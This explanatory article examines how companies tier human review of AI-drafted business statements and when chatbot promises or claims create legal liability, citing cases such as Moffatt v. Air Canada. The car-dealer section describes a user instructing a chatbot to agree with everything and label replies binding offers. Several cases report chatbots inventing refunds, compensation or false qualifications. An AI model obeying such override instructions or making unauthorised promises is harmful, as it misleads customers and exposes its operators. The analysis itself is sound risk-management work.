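# Risk tiers for AI-assisted business statements: deciding which summaries, messages and promises need review

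## What is being sorted, and why not review everything alike?

Risk tiering of AI-assisted business writing means sorting texts by how much harm an error could do and reviewing the riskier ones more carefully. These texts include replies to support tickets, sales emails, renewal notices, and summaries of what a customer owes and has on order. Companies increasingly let AI systems write the first draft. In *AI Adoption Research*, a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 49% of businesses that use or plan to use AI named sales as an area for it, and 46% named customer service.

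Most AI-assisted business statements report facts. Some promise a price, a delivery date, a refund or a feature, and some of those promises legally bind the company. Most companies don't have enough staff to review every statement as carefully as a promise deserves, but if they review none, mistakes in the promises may go uncaught.

### From customer records to the customer

In an invented example, an employee at a commercial oven supplier is about to phone a customer, a bakery. The billing system shows £1,240 outstanding, including a £60 late fee. The order system shows a replacement door seal with an estimated dispatch date of 14 May. According to notes from last week's call, the bakery asked the supplier to drop the late fee, and the agent promised to check with finance. When the employee opens the bakery's page, an AI system combines the three records into a summary: "Balance £1,240.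 Replacement seal ships 14 May. Late fee of £60 to be waived."

Two of those three sentences have drifted from the records. An estimate has become a date, and a request has become a decision.

The text is an *account summary*, a short report for staff or for the customer on one customer's position (balance, contract, orders, open issues). It starts as a *draft*, meaning text that an AI system has produced or helped to produce and that has not yet reached its reader. *Release* is the moment it reaches someone who may rely on it, whether a person or a program sends it. The summary is therefore released as soon as it appears on the employee's screen, because she may act on what she reads. But it is still an internal note, so if she calls finance and learns that nobody has approved the waiver, the error has wasted a few minutes and the company has not told the bakery anything.

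Suppose instead that she pastes two of the sentences into an email and tidies them: "Your replacement seal ships on 14 May, and we will waive the £60 late fee." When she sends it, the text becomes a *customer-facing statement*, meaning any statement released to a customer or prospective customer in the company's name. The wording has hardly changed, but the company is now speaking to the bakery, which may return its hired oven on the 14th and pay £1,180 as a result.

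Someone looking only at the software could easily miss this step, because the summary tool did the same job in both cases. The step can also happen without an email, if the employee reads the summary aloud over the phone. If the supplier lets the system post summaries straight to a customer portal, there is no internal stage, and the bakery is the first to read the mistake.

A *commitment* is a statement that the company will do, give, allow or refrain from something, such as "We will waive the £60 late fee." "Your balance is £1,240" is not a commitment, though a wrong balance can do damage too. The sentence about the seal is harder to classify because it is worded as a report on a schedule, but most customers would take it as a promised date.

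A *review tier* is a class of drafts or actions that receive the same kind of checking. One supplier might have a supervisor read the fee email before it goes out (*pre-release review*). Another might send it immediately and have someone check a sample of the week's emails on Friday (*post-release review*), several days after the bakery received its answer.

### Applications, drafts and actions

Some companies assign a risk tier to a whole AI application, some to each draft, and some to each thing an AI system can do. Published schemes often don't distinguish between these approaches.

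*Use-case tiering* assigns one tier to a whole application before the company deploys it. In *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*, Mills, Bickford and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy BCG describe an assistant that summarises internal meetings and drafts follow-up emails for the organiser to send. They place it in their lightest tier, where the team can go ahead without waiting for approval. That tier is sensible for the assistant in general, but it isn't based on any particular email, so it stays the same even if a follow-up goes to a client and confirms a discount.

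With *output tiering*, the company assigns each draft a tier based on its content and who will read it. The oven supplier could use one summary tool for every email but send an email out directly if it only states the balance, and hold it for a supervisor if it mentions a waiver. Two emails to the same customer on the same day can therefore fall into different tiers.

*Action tiering* applies to AI agents, systems that can operate other software and carry out several steps by themselves. The company assigns a tier to each action the agent can take. Patel sets out such tiers in *When AI Agents Can Act, Permission Rules Are the New Guardrails*, an editorial for customer-service managers. In this scheme, an agent may look up an order's status freely, prepare a reply but not send it, and issue a refund only after approval or verification.

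Both of these sources mix criteria. Mills and colleagues sort applications, but their example of a prohibited application is an agent that could change customers' account settings or start transactions without human approval, so the actions decide the application's tier. Patel sorts actions, but the list of cases that often need stricter approval includes frustrated customers as well as refunds and address changes, and a customer's mood is a feature of the conversation rather than of the action. A scheme can reasonably use several criteria at once, but a company that adopts one needs to know what its tiers sort, because each choice leaves a different gap.

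For commitments, the gap in action tiering matters most. Patel treats a wrong answer about a returns policy as a "content risk" and reserves "operational risk" for agents that can issue a refund, change an address or cancel an order. That distinction helps little in the bakery's case, because the email about the late fee gives the bakery grounds to withhold £60 whether or not any software has touched the ledger. An agent with permission to send email can create many such commitments. Sending a message is itself an action, and its risk depends on what is in the message. Patel comes close to granting this when suggesting that managers begin by asking which customer commitments an agent could "create, change or reverse".

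### The arithmetic of reviewing everything

The argument for tiers is largely about reviewers' time, and a calculation shows its force. All the figures in it are invented. A company produces 2,000 drafts a day, and a reviewer needs three minutes to check one:

2,000 drafts × 3 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours of review a day

If a reviewer can manage seven hours of careful reading in a working day, the company needs more than fourteen people who do nothing else. Now suppose that it sends only a tenth of the drafts to pre-release review:

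200 drafts × 3 minutes = 600 minutes = 10 hours of review a day

Two people can cover that, with time to spare.

Perhaps the better argument starts from the hours of review a company will pay for, since few companies would hire the fourteen reviewers. A company that has ten hours of review a day and treats every draft alike can give each one 18 seconds, enough to notice a wrong name but not to open the contract. A company willing to pay for fifty hours could give 200 selected drafts fifteen minutes each. That would cost half as much as the uniform three-minute check, and the reviewer would have time to call finance about the fee. Mills and colleagues make the same complaint about the approval of whole applications, where low-risk requests "rob high-risk initiatives of the deep attention they deserve".

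A light tier may let a costly promise through. In the invented company, 1,800 drafts a day now go out unread. If one in a thousand contains a mistaken promise that the sorting missed, that makes 1.8 a day, or nine in a five-day week. The company saves 90 hours of review a day, or 450 a week, worth £13,500 at £30 an hour. The light tier therefore saves money as long as the average missed promise costs less than £1,500, even if full review would have caught all nine. The company comes out far ahead if the mistakes are waived late fees, but it may not if they are promises to hold a price for five years. One such promise to a large customer could wipe out many months of savings, so the average is a poor guide when a few errors cost far more than the rest.

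The company also has to decide which tenth of the drafts to review. If an employee must read all 2,000 to choose them, most of the saved hours are lost, so the company has to sort by a fixed rule, by document type or with another piece of software. Any of these methods will sometimes misclassify a promise as a routine notice, and no reviewer will see that draft before the customer does.

### How much do companies check now?

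McKinsey's *The state of AI* (March 2025) provides the most direct figure. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar material), 27% said that employees review all of its content before use. McKinsey's example was a check "before a customer sees a chatbot's response". A similar share said that their organisations check 20% or less, and Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the findings puts that share at 30%. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to report that people review everything. The survey had 1,491 participants from 101 nations and ran from 16 to 31 July 2024, so the 27% figure describes mid-2024, although it is often treated as a 2025 figure.

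No later McKinsey figure replaces it, but McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), a survey of 1,993 participants between 25 June and 29 July 2025, reports on a related practice, whether organisations "have defined processes to determine how and when model outputs need human validation". Among "AI high performers", respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and with significant value, 65% said yes, compared with 23% of the others. The high performers numbered only 109, so roughly 26% of all respondents, before any weighting, worked somewhere with a settled way of deciding what a person must check, which is the minimum that any tiering scheme requires. The gap between the groups does not show that such rules produce profits, because companies that are well run in other respects may have both.

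*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), published in August, reports McKinsey's next survey, which had 1,719 participants in 97 nations between 4 May and 8 June. It again covers whether an organisation has "determined how and when model outputs need a human in the loop", but gives no figure for the share of output that people check. Meanwhile, 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, and 47% of all respondents were scaling chatbots. The 2024 figures on checking predate most of this growth in use, and there is no good reason to assume that review has kept pace. In the 2025 survey, 30% of respondents had already experienced a negative consequence from inaccurate AI output (Wilkinson, 2026, *McKinsey's State Of AI*).

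DSIT's more reassuring figures for Britain do not contradict McKinsey's, because DSIT asked about the extent of oversight and not the proportion of output that receives it. Among businesses using AI, 84% reported at least some human input or checking of AI outputs or decisions, 67% reported significant input or checking, and 2% reported none. A firm could truthfully report significant checking if its staff rewrite every marketing text but its chatbot answers customers alone. The interviewers spoke to 3,500 businesses by telephone between February and May 2025, about 700 of which used AI. They asked for whoever was responsible for technology, and DSIT accepts that the survey does not cover AI use that the organisation does not know about.

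Workers describe looser habits. Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, based on a December 2025 survey of 1,012 employed US adults, reports that 40% review AI output every time, 25% most of the time and 35% rarely or only occasionally. These percentages deserve little weight because the publisher sells résumé software and 59% of respondents had not used AI tools for work at all, which leaves it unclear whose habits the figures describe. Opinion about the need for review is clearer. According to HR Dive, a 2026 survey by Connext Global found that only 17% of US adults consider workplace AI reliable without human oversight. Another 35% trust it after light review, and 35% after dedicated oversight.

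None of these surveys separates a balance notice from a promised refund, which limits what they can show about tiering. The invented company that reviews a carefully chosen tenth of its drafts would fall into McKinsey's group that checks 20% or less, along with companies that check whatever they have time for. A company that gives each draft 18 seconds would count among the 27% that review everything.

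## When does an AI-written statement bind the company?

The email waiving the bakery's £60 late fee contains a commitment, but this is a *binding commitment* only if the law would enforce it against the supplier. Courts usually decide what a company has promised by considering how a reasonable recipient would have understood its words. It matters little whether an employee, a template or a language model produced them.

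A statement can bind a company by becoming part of a contract or by describing goods that the company then sells. In either case, the company may object that whoever sent the statement had no authority to speak for it. All three issues could arise if the oven supplier also sold in the United States and its AI system wrote to a café in Ohio, "We will sell you the Model 6 for $8,400 if you order by 30 June, and it bakes 120 loaves an hour."

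### Offer, acceptance and something in return

A contract usually begins with an *offer*, a statement that would lead a reasonable recipient to believe that saying yes will close the deal. The Ohio sentence is an offer because it names a product, a price and a deadline, and addresses one customer. If the café answers "We'll take one" on 12 June, the supplier has sold an oven for $8,400. The sale is binding even though nobody at the supplier had that price in mind, unless the café knew or should have known that it was a mistake.

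"The Model 6 starts at around $8,400" would probably not be an offer, because it leaves the price open and invites the café to ask for a quotation. The two wordings are so similar that a drafting system can easily replace one with the other, just as an estimated dispatch date became a firm one in the bakery's account summary.

A company can normally withdraw an offer until the customer accepts it. Section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the model statute behind the sales law of US states, makes an exception when a merchant promises in a signed writing to hold an offer open. The merchant must then hold it open for the stated period, up to three months, even if the customer has paid nothing for the promise. "We will hold this price until 30 June" is a promise to hold the offer open, but "If you order by 30 June" may only set the date on which the offer lapses. A promise to hold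 a price for five years protects the customer for three months at most if the customer gives nothing in return. If the customer accepts the five-year price as part of a supply contract, however, the company must honor it for all five years.

Common-law courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, known as *consideration*, and the bakery gives nothing for the waiver of its late fee. In England, a promise to accept less than a customer owes is therefore not a binding contract by itself. The bakery could still argue *promissory estoppel*, a doctrine under which a court can hold a company to such a promise if the customer has acted on it and breaking it would be unfair. A US supplier would find it harder to go back on a waiver, because section 2-209 of the UCC lets the parties change a contract for goods without consideration. The same email might therefore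 bind the supplier in Ohio but leave it room to argue otherwise in England. A reviewer can't work that out in three minutes, so a company that sells in both places would do better to treat every waiver as binding.

### Who can speak for the company?

An employee has *actual authority* to make a promise if the company has given her reason to believe it wants her to make it, for instance through her job description or a manager's instruction. Suppose the Model 6 has a list price of $9,600 and the supplier's salespeople need approval for any discount above 10%. The AI system drafts an email offering a 12.5% discount, and a salesperson sends it without noticing the figure. She had no actual authority to offer that discount.

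The promise probably binds the supplier anyway, because she had *apparent authority*. A representative has this power to bind a company when the company has led an outsider to reasonably believe that she has it. The café cannot see the discount policy, only a job title in sales, a company email address and perhaps past quotations that the supplier honoured. The belief must come from something the company has done, so a technician does not gain the power just by signing himself "head of pricing". The belief must also be reasonable, which would be hard for the café to show if its supply agreement stated that large discounts need a manager's signature.

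The idea of authority fits less well when a program sends the message with no employee involved. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not an agent. On that view, a chatbot's words are the company's words, like a misprinted price list, and the chatbot's authority hardly matters. If a court instead treats the chatbot like an employee, the other party can argue that it had apparent authority. The defence that the chatbot had no authority to make the statement is therefore weaker than it sounds.

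According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, a chatbot's lack of authority may settle whether it changed the terms of a contract, but still leave open claims such as waiver, estoppel and deceptive practice. Much depends on the setting the company has created. In the commentary's example, a customer has far better reason to rely on a payment deadline from a chatbot that addresses her by name inside her account than on office hours looked up by a chatbot on a public page.

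### Facts that become warranties

The second half of the Ohio sentence, "it bakes 120 loaves an hour", is probably an *express warranty* under section 2-313 of the UCC, even though it contains no explicit promise. A seller creates an express warranty by making a statement of fact or a promise that relates to the goods and becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller need not use the word "warrant" or intend to give a warranty.

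The same section excludes mere opinion and praise, which lawyers call *puffery*. "The best oven for a busy café" is puffery because nobody could measure whether it is true, whereas the café could check a claim about the number of loaves by counting them. "It will easily cope with your morning rush" falls between the two. The café's case would be stronger if it had just told the chatbot that it sells 500 loaves before nine o'clock, because the reply would then read as an answer about those 500 loaves.

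If the oven bakes only 90 loaves an hour, the usual measure of damages is the difference between what the oven is worth and what it would have been worth if the statement had been true. Suppose those values are $6,500 and $8,400. The supplier then owes $1,900, even if the AI system took the figure from the page for a larger model, because the café does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

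This rule complicates any scheme that reviews promises but not factual statements. A specification in a sales email can cost the company as much as a discount, even without words like "will" or "guarantee" that a reviewer or filter might look for. The same specification in an internal account summary creates no warranty until someone passes it on to a buyer. Section 2-313 covers only goods, so other rules would apply to a similar statement about a repair service.

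### Contracts that no person reviewed

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one, for example when the person clicks a button knowing the program will then complete the order. Other law, such as the Uniform Commercial Code, determines the contract's terms.

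Section 14 applies to *automated transactions*, those in which no individual ordinarily reviews the messages of at least one party. If the supplier's chatbot quotes $8,400 and takes the café's order by itself, the supplier cannot avoid the contract because no employee saw the quotation. If a salesperson reads and sends the AI's draft, and someone at the café reads it, section 14 is not needed, because she has made an ordinary offer by email. Skipping review therefore gives the company no legal advantage. Under section 10 of UETA, an individual who makes an error while dealing with a program can sometimes undo the transaction if the program gave her no chance to correct it. The section gives the company no matching right when its own program makes the error.

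In July 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a more detailed template that has no legal force until a state enacts it. Under Article 5, as under UETA, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 deals with *attribution*, meaning whose action an output counts as. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this. Otherwise, the output counts as the action of the person who uses the system to produce such outputs. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists factors that may identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. A supplier that rents its chatbot from a software vendor is therefore likely to remain responsible to the café for the quotation, though it may have a separate claim against the vendor. The supplier cannot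 avoid attribution merely because the output was unexpected.

Under Article 8, which states may leave out, the customer may not rely on an output if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. The parties can agree otherwise. A price of $84 for the Model 6 would probably meet both conditions. The unauthorised 12.5% discount would fail the second, because a discount of that size looks like ordinary business.

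The first condition may become harder for companies to meet over time. It depends on what the company could reasonably have expected, not on what it did expect, and every widely reported chatbot mistake makes the next one easier to foresee. A company could answer that it expected occasional errors but not this one, and UNCITRAL gives that answer some support by tying the test to the circumstances of the particular action. Businesses that trade with each other through software can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing on rules in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft standard terms for this, although the European Law Institute had not approved the May version.

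### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

Article 8 resembles the older doctrine of *unilateral mistake*, which lets a company escape a contract if it was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that Singapore's courts set out the modern rule in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*. There, a website offered laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and a group of buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them. The judges held the contracts void because the buyers had known about the mistake.

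That approach requires a buyer whose state of mind a court can examine. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), both sides had traded through programs. B2C2 used an algorithm to buy and sell cryptocurrency on Quoine's exchange. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's software removed the normal prices from the exchange, and the platform made other customers' accounts buy at whatever prices remained. B2C2's program sold to them at about 250 times the market rate, according to Asia Law Network. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and Quoine argued that the mistake had made the trades void.

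B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had written the extreme prices into the code months earlier. According to Quimbee's trial summary, *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd*, he added these "deep prices" in June 2016 to cover the firm's risks in an uncertain market. Because a program has no knowledge, the judges considered what Boonen had known. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the court asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept such an offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that mistake. The relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the contract was formed. The trial judge had considered only the time of writing, so the appeal judges' test also covers a programmer who later notices the problem and leaves the program running.

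Quoine lost on this point by four judges to one. The majority also held that there had been no mistake about a term of the contracts, since the buyers' error concerned how the platform would behave. The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach is appealing in a case this extreme, but it would leave automated traders less sure that a completed trade was final.

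*Quoine* matters most for companies whose customers use purchasing software. Suppose the oven supplier's sales agent omits two zeros and offers the Model 6 for $84, and a restaurant chain's purchasing agent accepts within a second. Following *Quoine*, a court would examine what the people who built and ran the purchasing agent knew before the sale. If they had only told it to buy cheap ovens, the supplier might have to deliver. The supplier would have a much better case if they had written, "Some sales bots drop zeros, so accept those offers at once."

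The judges were dealing with deterministic programs, however, which always give the same output for the same input, so Boonen could work out in advance what his code would do. Nobody can predict a language model's replies in the same way, so a later court may have to look at how the company tested, instructed and monitored the system.

### Two car dealers

The best-known chatbot promise was never tested in court. In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology executive, told the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with everything he said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and said his budget was one dollar. The chatbot agreed, but the dealer did not sell him the car.

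Bakke would have had a weak case, because he had dictated the words he would have needed to rely on and knew that the dealer had not chosen the price. A reasonable person would also have taken the offer of a one-dollar Tahoe as a joke. It was hardly more plausible than the television advertisement in *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), which offered a Harrier fighter jet for seven million Pepsi points. A US court refused to treat that advertisement as a serious offer.

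A less extravagant dispute followed in June 2026. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* (Hughes, 2026), which draws on a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, describes a dealer's chatbot offering to buy back Zack Giacomelli's BMW X3 for enough to cover what he still owed on his loan. The dealer then phoned him to revoke the offer. No court ruling on this dispute is known either.

Giacomelli's position looks much stronger than Bakke's, because Hughes describes the offer as reasonable. If the price was plausible, Giacomelli had no cause to suspect an error, and the dealer would probably fail if it argued mistake. The dealer has a better defence in timing, because it could withdraw the offer freely until Giacomelli accepted it, and a buy-back offer that depended on an inspection might not yet have been an offer at all. The BMW dispute is the more useful one for companies to study,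 because staff can spot a one-dollar car without training, but a price a few thousand dollars too generous looks normal to both the reviewer and the customer.

### The 100,000-yuan promise

A Chinese court has ruled directly on a promise that a chatbot made up. The fullest account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报. In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose chat app about applying to a university, and the app gave inaccurate information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the app repeated the claim and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the claim was wrong. After he supplied the university's own admissions information, the app admitted its error and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that ran the app.

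The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations* dates the judgment to December 2025, and most of the press coverage followed in January. Under Chinese law the promise could bind the company only if it was the company's *declaration of intent*, an outward expression of a will to create legal effects. The judges gave four reasons why it was not, which 浙江法治报 sets out:

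- An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot act as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model as a tool to form or convey its own intentions.
- Ordinary social understanding and trade practice did not give the user reasonable grounds to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- There was no evidence that the company had ever indicated that it would accept being bound by what the model generated.

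In *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, a note from the law firm Gowling WLG, Liang concludes that AI providers are "not bound by hallucinated promises". This is too broad if it includes a shop whose chatbot discusses the shop's own refunds. Only the first reason for this conclusion applies to every AI system, and it does not settle the matter. A company can express its intentions through a machine that is not its agent, as it does when its website confirms an order.

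The remaining reasons depend on the facts, which are different for a company's own sales or support chatbot. The Hangzhou company offered a tool for general conversation and had not set it up to handle compensation. A retailer that connects a chatbot to its order system and invites customers to request refunds there is using the chatbot to communicate its own decisions. Customers also have more reason to believe a shop's chatbot about a refund than a general chat app about a payment of 100,000 yuan. If the retailer advertises that its assistant can settle claims on the spot, the advertisement may even be the outward sign of willingness that was missing in Hangzhou.

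Chinese lawyers have made similar distinctions. Mondaq's *AI“犯错”，谁之过？* notes that the court rejected the promise on the facts of the case, and distinguishes general chat services from those that companies build for a particular commercial use. In *AI客服“转人工”难？* (2026), published by the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, the lawyer Liao Huaixue argues that customers may reasonably rely on an AI system in a company's official service channel if the company has let it perform tasks such as confirming orders and has given no clear warning of the risk.

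These are opinions, and no known Chinese judgment on a company's own service chatbot confirms them. In August 2026, the China Consumers Association reported that businesses were refusing to honour AI promises about fees, discounts and after-sales service that customers had relied on, according to 法治日报's *《顾客联络服务 人工与智能客户服务协同要求》实施 AI与人工客服流转规则有“标”可依* (2026). Some businesses replied that AI answers did not represent the company's position. In September, the Supreme People's Court issued general guidance on AI disputes. Zhao reports in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the guidance makes fault the normal basis of liability for AI-related torts (civil wrongs). Whether a promise forms a contract is a separate question.

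Courts elsewhere have rejected companies' attempts to avoid responsibility for misleading information from their chatbots. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a German appeal court rejected a medical practice's argument that its website chatbot was a third party. Air Canada lost *Moffatt v. Air Canada* on negligent misrepresentation. Neither case establishes that a chatbot's promise is a contract.

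### Disclaimers and "subject to approval"

Writing "subject to approval" in the message itself does more to prevent a contract than any other wording companies use to protect themselves. A statement is not an offer if the recipient has reason to know that the company must still agree. If the AI system writes, "We can sell you the Model 6 for $8,400, subject to our sales manager's approval," and the café says yes, the café is only asking to buy at that price, and the manager can refuse. English businesses use "subject to contract" to similar effect.

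Requiring a manager's approval can stop protecting the company if the company acts as though the deal were complete. In *RTS Flexible Systems v Müller* (2010), the UK Supreme Court found a binding contract even though the draft terms required signatures that the parties never gave, because both sides had gone ahead with substantial work. A supplier runs a similar risk if it ships an oven to a café before the supplier's manager has looked at the price, or if its software automatically sends the "Approved" message the café was waiting for.

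A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" is much weaker. The café learns from it that some answers are wrong, but not that the $8,400 price is provisional. The commentary on Mondaq argues that disclaimers "are not incantations" and that a warning counts for less if the company puts the chatbot in its official app, gives it access to accounts, lets it answer without qualification and makes staff hard to reach. The Hangzhou company had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and beside the conversation, which helped show that it had not been careless. The same warnings might not have protected a retailer that had invited customers to settle refunds by chat.

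Some companies state in their terms of use that the chatbot cannot make or change a contract. Such a clause can defeat apparent authority if the customer knew about it or should have known. It is less convincing if the customer had no real opportunity to read it. The company also weakens the clause each time it honours one of the chatbot's quotations, because apparent authority arises from such conduct.

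None of this wording gives the supplier much protection for the chatbot's statement about the 120 loaves. Under section 2-316 of the UCC, a disclaimer has no effect to the extent that it cannot reasonably be reconciled with an express warranty, so a seller cannot state a baking rate and then disclaim all statements about performance. A final written contract offers better protection. If the café signs one that both parties intend as the complete record of their agreement, the UCC's parol evidence rule may prevent the café from relying on what the chatbot wrote earlier. The supplier would still have to deal with any claim that the statement was misleading.

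Consumers often have more protection than business customers, such as a café. Under section 50 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. The trader can qualify the statement on the same occasion, but a clause elsewhere in its terms cannot exclude liability for it. A warning beside a chatbot's answer is therefore more likely to limit the company's liability than one on a separate legal page.

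A warning protects a company least when it comes after the promise. The 人民日报客户端 (*People's Daily* app) report *被AI客服“答非所问”折磨？* (2026) describes a delivery rider who contested a 50-yuan fine. The platform's chatbot agreed to refund it, but an employee then told him that the chatbot's replies were for reference only. If the promise was already binding, that explanation came too late to change it. Wu Yansong, who helped to draft China's new national standard for AI customer service, argues in the same report that a business cannot refuse to honour a promise simply because an algorithm generated it.

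The standard took effect on 1 September 2026 and relies on procedure more than on warnings. 人民日报海外版 reports that an AI system may explain the rules on prices, discounts, refunds, compensation and contract changes. It may also collect documents and open a case, but a member of staff or a set procedure should give the final confirmation. The standard is voluntary, though regulators and courts may refer to it. If a company follows it, a message that says "subject to approval" really does go through an approval step, and the company can show a court who approved a refund and when.

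## What liability can a statement carry if it promises nothing?

A company can be liable for statements that only give information, such as "Your balance is £1,240" or "Customers can claim the discount after they travel." It might well put these in its lightest review tier because they promise nothing, but if one is wrong and a customer loses money by believing it, the company may have to compensate the customer, even though it made no offer and gave no warranty. It may also lose the right to insist on the correct figure, or break a consumer law before anyone loses money.

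### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought a flight out for C$794.98 and, five days later, a flight home for C$845.38. An employee told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed claiming it after travel.

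Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference. However, one of its representatives admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the dispute as one of *negligent misrepresentation*, a term that Moffatt, who had no lawyer, never used. This is a tort, so the claimant does not need to show that the statement became part of a contract. There are five things to prove:

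- The company owed the claimant a duty of care. Air Canada owed one because Moffatt was its customer.
- The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy.
- The company made the statement negligently. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
- The claimant reasonably relied on it. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
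- The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The argument would have failed for a human employee too, since companies are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work.

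The airline's other main defence was that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but did not provide the relevant ones.

Rivers awarded the difference between the price of the two flights and what they would have cost at the bereavement fare, which he put at C$650.88. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02. (The decision's own figures give damages of C$670.88. Two of its additions are each out by C$10, both in the airline's favour.)

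Moffatt therefore ended up paying roughly the fare the chatbot had described, and the wrong description cost Air Canada about as much as a binding promise would have.

### Would another court agree?

*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts. Rivers decided it on written submissions, with an Air Canada employee representing the airline, and according to the commentary on Mondaq, it is not controlling precedent in the United States. There was also little evidence. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) points out that the airline could have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot, then argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. A company making that argument will need records of its testing and review. Even good records may not help much if anyone could have found the error by asking the chatbot one obvious question.

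English law is harder on the company when a false statement of fact persuades a customer to enter a contract. To avoid liability under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the company must prove that it believed the statement on reasonable grounds. The customer does not have to prove carelessness. Belief is difficult to prove if an AI system wrote the statement and nobody read it, because no employee believed it. The company might argue that it reasonably trusted the system as a whole, but no known judgment settles whether that is enough.

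Later rulings have mostly followed *Moffatt* in treating a chatbot's words as the company's own. Aesthetify, a German beauty clinic run by two doctors, had called its chatbot a third party, but the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against it in May 2026. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment. The chatbot had told a visitor that both doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and asked whether the visitor would like an appointment. Neither doctor held that qualification, and two other specialist titles the chatbot gave them do not exist.

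The clinic argued that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own material, which contained no such statement. It also argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' accurate profiles. The judges upheld the whole claim and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each further violation. They relied partly on the clinic's ability to control the chatbot's answers, which it showed after the complaint by stopping the false ones with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the clinic may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

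The Hamm case arose under German rules that prohibit misleading commercial practices likely to lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Unlike a claimant alleging negligent misrepresentation, the consumer organisation did not have to show that the clinic had been careless or find a patient who had booked an appointment or lost money. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against a deceptive statement without proving intent. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without first going to court.

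DLA Piper sees *Moffatt* and the Hamm ruling as signs that courts are "effectively" holding companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for their chatbots. That describes Hamm better than *Moffatt*, where negligence was still one of the five elements and the airline offered no evidence to dispute it. A record of careful checking could defeat a negligence claim, but it would not make a false statement about a doctor's qualifications any less misleading.

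A business can be sued by the people or companies its statements describe, as well as by those who read them. In May 2026 the Munich regional court held a search engine's operator directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI-generated summaries (LG München I, 2026). Two publishers had sued Google after its AI Overviews described them as running scams. Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026) reports that the judges rejected Google's argument that users could check the source links. The oven supplier could face a similar complaint from a courier if its AI system falsely told customers that the courier had lost their parcels through fraud.

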